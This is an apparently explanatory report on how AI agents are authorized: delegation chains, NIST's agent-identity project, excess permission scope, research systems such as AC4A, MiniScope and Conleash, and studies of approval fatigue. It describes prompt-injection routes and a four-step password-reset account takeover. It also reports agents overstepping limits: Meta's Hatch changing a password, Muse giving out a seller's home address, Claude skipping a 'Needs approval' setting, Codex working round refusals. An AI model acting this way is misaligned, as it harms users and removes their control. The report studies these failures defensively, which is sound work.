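Delegation also stops being a chain when two agents use the same sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues note that it can branch and merge. Suppose the user also has a travel assistant that sends passport scans to the same scan reader. Let R be the receipts that the first assistant may share, and P the passport scans that the travel assistant may share.

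If the scan reader holds both permissions all the time, it can reach R ∪ P, which is more than either assistant could pass on, even though each delegation was narrow. Hidden text in a receipt could then lead it to open the passport scan and include the passport number in its reply to the receipts assistant. Restricting the scan reader to the files that both permissions cover, R ∩ P, would prevent this, but it could then open nothing, because no file is in both sets.

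The better solution is to attach the permission to each job instead of to the worker. The scan reader would open a receipt under R and a passport under P, and keep no memory between the two. This is close to the capabilities Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. The drawback is that the worker has to start afresh for each job and cannot reuse earlier results.

Sharing also complicates logging and the withdrawal of access. A log entry that names only the scan reader doesn't show which assistant it was working for, so each entry must record the whole chain back to the user. If the user disconnects the travel assistant, the scan reader should lose P and keep R, but the system can do this only if it stored the two separately.

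### The NIST project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project on these problems in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would build working examples from existing standards and commercial products, rather than offer a new standard, and then publish a practice guide for organisations.

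The proposal covers five areas: telling agents apart from people, controlling what agents may do, linking each agent to a specific user, logging its actions under its own identity, and tracking where its prompts and data came from. The last area corresponds to the provenance graph. The candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity. Another is SCIM, which automates creating and removing identities across systems and could help a company retire an agent's accounts.

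Much of the paper consists of questions, some very basic. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The last question would come up constantly with an agent shared by people who have different rights.

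The comment period closed on April 2. NIST received around 650 emailed responses, according to a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, but more favoured adapting them. In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system operating it, which is essentially the design with both names on the credential.

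NIST has also decided to include consumer uses in the project. The concept paper had concentrated on agents inside companies and left individuals' agents for possible later work. The change makes the project more relevant to someone with a receipts assistant, but also much harder, because no single organisation controls the agent, the mailbox and the expense site.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises ten design principles that NIST published in October. Under these principles, each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

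The project's name now refers to "SI agents", because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists the project as still accepting comments on a rolling basis. The centre has released a summary of the responses. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The demonstrations and the practice guide are still to come.

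## How much does one approval cover?

One approval can cover far more than the user had in mind, even when everyone knows which agent is acting and for whom. Let S be the scope, the set of actions an approval allows, and let N be the set of actions the task needs. The *excess scope* is S \ N, the actions that the approval allows but the task doesn't need.

Suppose a mailbox holds 20,000 messages, and an expense claim needs the receipts in 12 of them. The mail provider's only read permission covers the whole mailbox. If opening one message counts as one action, S contains 20,000 actions, N contains 12, and the excess is 19,988, or 99.94% of the grant. If 40 new messages arrive each day, the grant will cover another 14,600 after a year without further approval.

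N is hard to determine in practice. The assistant has to open some messages to learn that they are not receipts, so a workable grant would cover somewhat more than 12 messages. The count is also a poor measure of danger, since one passport scan can matter more than thousands of newsletters.

Excess scope is common in the add-ons people install. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It found that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, had more privilege than their tasks required.

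### The dimensions of scope

A grant can be narrow in one respect and wide open in another. For the receipts assistant, seven dimensions matter:

| Dimension | A tight limit | What passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Messages containing this week's receipts | Any message in the mailbox |
| Operation | Read a message | Delete or send one |
| Arguments | Search for receipts dated this week | Search for "password" |
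| Recipient | The employer's expense site | Any website |
| Purpose | This Friday's claim | An unrelated task next month |
| Amount | Claims of up to $200 | A $4,000 claim |
| Number of uses | One submission a week | The same claim, filed repeatedly |

Recipient and amount are, strictly speaking, also arguments, because the model fills them in when it writes a tool call. They have their own rows because they determine who receives the data and how much money moves. OAuth scopes usually restrict neither. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not the particular values the user's task implies. A server that receives a valid token therefore cannot distinguish the transfer the user wanted from any other transfer the scope permits.

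Surapani and colleagues add another possible limit, on how much data a tool returns to the model. A mail search could return whole messages or only senders, dates and subject lines. The shorter result would let the assistant find likely receipts without reading the full text of every match.

The number of actions an approval allows is the product of the options in each dimension. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Documents holds 300 files and the browser can upload to 40 websites, which makes 12,000 possible uploads. Restricting the recipient to the expense site leaves 300, and also restricting the files to this week's five receipts leaves five. Even if a service offers no way to limit one dimension, limiting another can remove most of the actions the task doesn't need.

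### What counts as the same action

Software that stores an approval needs a rule for deciding which later calls match it. Suppose the receipts assistant can run commands on the user's computer, and the user approves a `find` command that lists the PDF files in the Receipts folder. The table shows how the software would handle later commands under four possible rules. "Asks" means the software stops and requests a new approval.

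| Later command | Any command (tool name) | Commands starting with `find` | Anything in Receipts | Reading in Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same search | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `find` across all of Documents | Passes | Passes | Asks | Asks |
| `find` in Receipts with the `-delete` option | Passes | Passes | Passes | Asks |
| `ls`, to list Receipts | Passes | Asks | Passes | Passes |
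| `curl`, to upload a receipt to an unknown website | Passes | Asks | Passes | Passes |

Matching by tool name is the loosest rule, because a single tool can run any command. Matching by prefix is both too loose and too strict. It allows a deletion that begins with the right word but blocks a harmless listing of the same folder. A crude prefix check would also allow a line that began with `find` and then ran an unrelated program. File permissions can't stop the upload in the last row, because the assistant is allowed to read the file. Stopping it takes a rule about recipients.

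*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. By default, the audited frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call. Unless the developer adds a check, an agent that has a tool can make any call with it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a stricter design for coding agents. It stores scopes as structured data and has a wrapper that recognises reading programs such as `grep`, `find` and `ls`. The host also sets a fixed limit on the whole task's authority before the agent sees any tool output or text from the code repository, so instructions hidden in a file can't raise that limit.

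If a rule required exact file names, the agent would have to ask the user again every Friday, because receipts have new names every week. People also might not read those requests.

### Six Windows folders, one choice

The experimental Windows setting that gives agents their own accounts treats Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos as a single resource. In the preview builds Microsoft described in December 2025, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests files from any of these folders. The user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice applies to all six folders. If granted, access includes both reading and writing.

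Because one approval covers all six folders, someone who lets the receipts assistant save PDFs in Documents also lets it alter the family photos. "Ask every time" limits how often the agent gets access, but each approval still covers every folder. Under Microsoft's own principles, listed on the same support page, agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and "Allow Always" for six folders falls well short of that. Grouping the folders does spare the user six separate questions. A cautious user could keep sensitive files in another part of their profile, where agent accounts have less access.

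The Downloads folder often contains files from strangers, while Documents contains the user's private records. One approval that covers both folders can therefore expose an agent to hostile text and give it access to data worth stealing.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Some grants also give access to things that no permission screen lists. A mailbox is the clearest case, because many websites treat control of an email address as proof of identity. An agent that can read mail and use a browser could take over another account in four steps:

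1. It opens a website's login page and selects "forgot password".
2. The website emails a reset link to the user.
3. The agent reads the message, which needs only read permission.
4. It opens the link in the browser and sets a new password.

Read-only access to a mailbox can give an agent control of any account whose password can be reset by email. Login codes sent by email create much the same risk. An account that also requires a code from the user's phone would be harder to take over, unless the agent can read the phone's messages too. An analyst should therefore list the mailbox together with the accounts that can be reset through it.

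Something like this may have happened at Meta. Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* (September 2026), relays The Information's reporting on Meta's internal tests of a consumer agent codenamed Hatch. In August, an employee reported that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then, without asking, changed the employee's password on a health-tracking site. Other testers reported that it sent an email without permission, revealed a password stored in a dedicated Gmail account, and moved Chase travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task.

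According to the same reporting, Meta built a "hard gate" that makes Hatch pause for approval before certain sensitive actions. It also built a vault for password-reset links and two-factor codes, and added checks for fraudulent websites. The public account does not establish how Hatch changed the password. The obvious explanation is a reset link, which would also explain the vault, but that is an inference. *Inside Meta's Efforts*, the original article in The Information, describes the safety work as an extensive effort ahead of release, so Meta's testing caught these faults before the public had the product.

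A vault of this kind helps only if it can identify the messages it should hold back. Websites word their reset emails in many different ways, and an email containing a link that logs the user straight in may not mention a password.

Instinct, a private-access personal assistant, sent an innocuous email from a user's account without checking with her, according to a complaint recorded in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. The user, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, disconnected Instinct from her email. Spear Street Technology, which operates Instinct, replied that it took such complaints seriously and had since blocked some actions. Kumari suggests that users may eventually choose separately whether an agent can read messages, draft replies or send them. With that choice, Stanton could have kept Instinct connected to her email without letting it send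 messages.

### How separate grants combine

Two modest permissions can together make it possible for private data to leak. The receipts assistant can read the tax return because it has access to the folder, and it can send the return elsewhere through the logged-in browser.

The number of routes grows faster than the number of approvals. An agent with three private sources and four ways to send data has 12 routes. Connecting one more messaging app adds three, one from each source, though the user approved only one connection and the prompt probably described only that app.

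Meta's design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, builds on the "lethal trifecta". It widens the third element, external communication, to include changing things, and allows an agent only two of the three elements in one session unless a human supervises it. Under this rule, someone should check the receipts assistant's claim before it goes out.

Data can also travel between agents. For example, one agent at a company might be able to read salaries and write to a shared folder, while another can read that folder and email customers. A reviewer who checked each agent separately would miss the route from the salaries to the customers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing such combinations at the design stage to find the ones that need an approval step or narrower permissions.

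### The keyboard sale

The best-documented consumer case involves Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026. According to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in October, Toronto content creator Matt Robb let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger arrived outside his house late at night to buy it. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, given the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived, messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

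Robb later learned that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse use his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. In effect, one approval let Muse read the address and talk to strangers, which was all it needed to send them the address. He said he had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

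On another item, Muse also seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, a mistake that no reading of the permission would excuse. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press without further comment, and had also contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong with the sale. The remaining dispute is mostly about what "always allow" should mean. Robb clearly did not understand the permission to cover the address disclosure, though the software may have applied it that way.

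Better limits would have been easier to build for some of these actions than for others. Software could hold any outgoing message that contained the user's home address. A minimum price is harder to enforce when the agent bargains in ordinary sentences, because "I could meet you halfway" contains no number to check. A marketplace could require offers to be made through a form with a price field, so that the software could reject any offer below the minimum.

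Another disagreement over Muse is about whether a user granted access at all. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without being given access. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in" and required both Apple's Full Disk Access setting and a Messages connector. Aten says he granted neither. In an October 2 update, Apple announced new Mac controls in response to agents' broad access to apps such as mail and messages, but did not name any company.

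### AC4A: limits on each resource

A research system called AC4A (Access Control for Agents) would let a user share June's calendar with an agent and keep July's private. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a resource paired with an action, such as "June 2026, read". Resources form a tree, so permission for a year includes its months and days.

In AC4A, the application's developer supplies two functions. One works out which permissions a tool call needs, based on its arguments. The other subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs. AC4A repeats the subtraction for each grant and allows the call only if nothing is left over. It checks each action separately, so permission to read June's calendar events cannot count towards permission to add one.

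The first function's accuracy affects how much access the user has to grant. In one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, a call reads a calendar from January 1 to February 15, 2026, which is 46 days. A precise function would request only those days, but one that rounds up to whole months would request all 59 days of January and February, and the user would have to grant access to 13 days the task doesn't read.

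AC4A also works on web pages. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over any part the agent isn't allowed to use. This improves on an agent that inherits the user's login, as the receipts assistant does. But page elements missing from the configuration stay visible by default, so a website redesign could expose something that AC4A used to hide.

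Sharma and Grossman tested the system on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June calendar events, the agent could not read July events or create one on June 29. It could search flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user added permission to create that booking. Even then, it could not read the credit card. The same permissions worked for tool calls and for web pages. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and report no success rates, so the tests show that the mechanism works in those cases, but not how often it would block legitimate work or how well ordinary users could set it up.

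Some limits are awkward to express in AC4A. It has no conditions on amounts, so to allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to create a separate "checkout under $200" resource. It also has no limit on the number of uses. A user might grant write permission for a date so the agent can move one meeting, and the agent could later use it to delete another. If the user has granted permission for both October and the whole of 2026, removing the October permission has no effect, because the 2026 permission still covers that month.

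AC4A can also use a language model to write permissions. In its "YOLO" mode, it deploys them without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

AC4A needs someone to describe each application's resources. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the OAuth scopes that services already publish and looks for the smallest set that covers a task.

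MiniScope first compares the methods, or individual operations, that each scope allows, and places scope A below scope B if B allows every method A does and more. Scope names alone can be misleading, as in Microsoft's Outlook, where "Mail.Read" looks like a subset of "Mail.ReadWrite" but is not one.

The agent then submits its planned tool calls, and a solver chooses scopes. Each scope v has a cost, which is the number of methods it allows. The variable x is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it does not:

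minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one selected scope covers every planned call.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than picking scopes for the task as a whole. In a hypothetical case, a task needs methods *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and four other methods, and a second allows *b* and three others. The two do not overlap, so together they allow nine methods. A third scope allows both *a* and *b* plus six others, for a total of eight. It is not the narrowest scope for either call, but it covers the task while allowing the fewest methods. Such choices come up often. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

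If the task needs a new permission scope, MiniScope prompts the user to refuse it or to allow it once, for the session, or always. The software holds the real credentials and checks every call against what the user has granted. Suppose the agent is replying to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent started with read-only access, so adding a deletion to its plan triggers a new permission prompt, which gives the user a chance to notice.

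Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write test requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared MiniScope's solver with language models that had to choose the permissions themselves. Commercial models found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. In the worst combination of model and kind of task, the model's choices allowed an average of 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's. The solver and its checks added 1–6% to running time.

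The solver also found that six of the connectors ChatGPT and Claude used at the time requested more than their listed tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when it needed 32, and its Google Calendar connector requested 12 when it needed 5. ChatGPT presented both as read-only, but their permissions allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra, though its Google Drive connector had an optional scope that allowed changes to files. This is the paper's most useful result in practice, because it shows that companies could have reduced excess scope with permissions that already existed.

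The evidence on user effort is weaker because no real people took part. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests for four kinds of user, who had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the time. When a language model played the user, MiniScope required a quarter as many confirmations as separate approval for each method would have.

MiniScope does not distinguish between actions within the same scope. A Slack permission typically lets an agent message anyone in the workspace, so an injected instruction could change the recipient without triggering a new permission request. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking arguments as an extension, but they left it out by default because they feared users would tire of the extra questions.

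A task may also have no single smallest set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. When Google lists several scopes for a method, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Two sets of scopes could therefore each be enough for a task without either containing the other. One might expose more of the user's files and the other more of their contacts. MiniScope's solver has to choose between them by cost, and counting the methods each set allows gives deleting a message the same weight as listing folder names. A user might reasonably prefer a set that allows more methods if none of them could destroy anything.

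*Beyond OAuth* proposes going further with PAuth, a system that derives permission for specific operations, including their arguments, from the user's request. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks on agents, and in a separate deployment of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Surapani and colleagues warn that requests can be ambiguous and that someone could manipulate a prompt to request a broader permission than the user intended. "Sort out my expenses", for example, does not specify a recipient or a maximum amount, so any software that turns it into a precise permission has to get those limits from somewhere else.

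## Can people judge what they are approving?

Most of the designs described so far ask the user for approval at some point. MiniScope asks when a task needs a wider scope, and Windows asks before an agent opens personal folders. These requests protect users only if users read them, understand them and sometimes refuse.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published the largest set of figures on this question. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of those prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a company engineering post from March 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which the company published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

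A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, so they clearly read some requests. However, a programmer might reject a plan because it is bad engineering, not because it is unsafe.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer.

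### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. This *automatic reviewer* blocked 937 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

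The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because they have already answered so many. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that won the comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

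### What software practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents at work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

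Their answers about what they would permit were fairly cautious:

| Request or circumstance | Survey response |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98.1% more likely to grant it |
| An isolated environment | 82.2% more likely to grant access |
| A clearly bounded scope | 81.3% more likely to grant access |
| Deleting files | 69.2% less likely to grant it |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less likely to grant it |
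| Sensitive data | 61.7% would never grant it |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% would never grant it |
| Administrator access to the computer | 56.1% would never grant it |

These are sensible instincts for programming, but some would mislead a person setting up a consumer assistant. Read-only access can be less safe than it sounds, because an agent that can read a mailbox may be able to reset the passwords of other accounts. Anyone who actually refused to share email could not use the receipts assistant.

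Practitioners also differed in how closely they watched an agent once it had started. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect it as it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits beforehand, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. Most watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and about a third relax after the agent has performed well several times. Deadlines also affect how much people check. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of the agent's output and shipped it once it passed a test. Checking at the end works when a programmer can revert the code, but it is too late if the agent has already sent an email.

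A refusal can also leave it unclear what the agent may still do. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without this distinction, if the user refuses to let the receipts assistant open a tax return in Documents, it might look for a copy in the mailbox.

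### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If people stop reading prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu and colleagues tested this idea with 205 adults in the United States, later excluding two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant. For 20 requests in areas such as travel, finance and health, they decided which data it could share, choosing between "always", "just this once", "not this time" and "never". Five of the requests included data that the task did not need, and participants saw a warning that this might happen.

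How often participants chose "always share" depended heavily on the type of task. They chose it for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. Older participants chose it less often, and those who knew AI well chose it more often. Participants who described travel as a privacy concern chose it for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% for participants overall. Within travel, participants were much more willing to always share a calendar than a cloud drive, because the drive held documents such as passport scans.

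Participants' mistakes depended heavily on whether they understood what the task required. Wu and colleagues also asked them to identify the data each task needed. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly recognised that it didn't. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data.

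Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from the participants' answers. They gave a language model a person's past decisions, some background about them, and recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. The model matched the person's real answer 85.1% of the time. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 66.9% without any past decisions, and adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8 percentage points.

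The figure for new users is weaker than it sounds, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, or 69%. A program that approved everything would have matched their answers slightly more often than the predictor did for new users, though unlike the predictor it would also have granted every request they refused. Even with a full history, the predictor still allowed 15.2% of the requests that the person had refused. It did poorly on payment details, but mostly by refusing to share what the person would have shared, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

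Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. That left out the requests people wanted to see again, which may well be the hardest to predict. People's decisions are also a questionable target for prediction. A predictor that copies them will copy people's oversharing, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals in real use may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference.

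### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide what the agent may do before it starts, when they are not busy with something else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other designs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

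One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automatic reviewer let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group each wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
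|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, though the second difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but any time they saved compared with approving every action was too small to be statistically reliable.

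The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. They then usually approved the prompts. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. They saw 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them.

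"Ask" was a reasonable choice for some categories. A single rule on spending had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they had not, so "allow" would have permitted both purchases and "never" would have blocked both. This reason does not apply to private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the user had requested. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, though they did not know in advance which actions would come up.

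People who wrote rules accepted 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. It isn't clear why. The comparison is uneven, because rule-writers who had set an action to "never" were not prompted about it. Writing a rule may also make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the study could not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects people.

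The study has other limits. Yan counted an action as overreach if it fell outside the assigned task, but a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The study did not involve anyone's real money or messages. The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so the 54% figure measures the participants' judgement, not the reviewer's ability to block them. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, but found a similar result among those assigned at random.

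### Turning one approval into a boundary

Conleash, a research system, tries to make an approval more specific without asking the user to foresee every case. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built it to sit between an agent's host and its tools. It handles a tool call in four steps:

1. A language model classifies the call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive it is, and what effect the call has, such as reading or writing.
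2. Fixed rules compare this description with the user's earlier approvals and with any prohibitions, such as "never send files outside this folder".
3. Conleash blocks a prohibited call and lets through one that an earlier approval covers. For anything else, it shows the user several approvals of different widths, such as this file or the whole folder.
4. It stores the user's choice as a rule for later calls.

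Li and colleagues describe a call as φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩, with one symbol for each property in step 1. An earlier approval φ′ covers the call if φ ⊑ φ′, meaning that the call is no broader than the approval in any of the four respects. The rule can also name particular files or recipients. If the receipts assistant's user approved uploads from the Receipts folder to the expense site, uploading the tax return would trigger a new prompt because it is stored elsewhere. Conleash also tracks sensitive data across calls, so an agent can't hide a private file by compressing it first.

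Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people, most of whom used AI agents at least daily. Only three said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Each person completed three tasks with Conleash and three with ordinary prompts offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Four of the six tasks included an escalation. In one, the agent emailed an update to the right company and then sent confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

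Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% using the ordinary prompts. The higher rate is less worrying than it would normally be because Conleash's lasting approvals had boundaries. They let 41.9% of tool calls through without prompting the user again, but calls outside a boundary still triggered a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash, and the other had no preference. Participants also read descriptions of ways "Always Allow" could go wrong, and most said they had not expected them, much as Matt Robb had not expected Muse to share his address.

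In three further tasks, a live agent worked under prohibitions that participants wrote in their own words. Conleash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", a wording many people would use.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions from six developers at two companies to see how often agents exceed earlier approvals in real work. Using Conleash's own definition of a boundary, they judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed one. Conleash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "Always Allow" caught none, since it approves every later call to the same tool. Because the crossings were identified using Conleash's definition, the result shows that Conleash applies that definition consistently to real work, not that it prevented 278 accidents.

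Catching a crossing also only produces another prompt. Li and colleagues report how often participants chose lasting approvals, but not how often they refused the escalations. Yan's participants approved many of the requests they should probably have refused. Conleash also cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", and its classification took 4.69 seconds per call without caching. For the receipts assistant's 30 calls, that would add more than two minutes every Friday. The delay hardly matters for a scheduled job but would irritate someone waiting for an answer.

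### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat and agent modes. All except ChatGPT's agent mode relied on frequent approval prompts for at least some actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

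The Claude chatbot had a less obvious problem, which was that it could skip an approval step the user had chosen. Users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but Claude created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner concluded that an automatic reviewer was sometimes deciding without telling the user. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Users could avoid the behaviour only by blocking the tool entirely.

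Codex handled this more openly. Its automatic reviewer was off by default and had a visible setting, though the setting applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT required in chat mode.

These products have changed since. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to an update to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In an October 22 update to its August post, Anthropic said the same default would reach most Claude apps on those plans the following week. OpenAI had also released a new version of Codex's reviewer by early August.

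Anthropic now says publicly that an automated check replaces most prompts, which answers part of Michael and Roesner's criticism. Its announcement does not address the "Needs approval" setting. People who choose that setting have asked to make the decision themselves, and silently deciding for them would be unacceptable even if the automated check were a better reviewer.

### Should software approve actions instead?

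Anthropic's experiment makes a good case for automatic approval of shell commands, because many programmers would otherwise approve them by reflex or run them without any check. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the rates in flagged sessions don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

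Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, often because it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In a session that Li and colleagues replayed, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. A person who saw that request might have approved it too, but would have had a chance to object. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

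People also judge better in some conditions than in others. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when they saw every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies are too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants probably did better partly because they answered only 18 prompts, each of which described in plain language what the agent would do, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Anthropic's testers had to spot a dangerous command in the middle of technical work.

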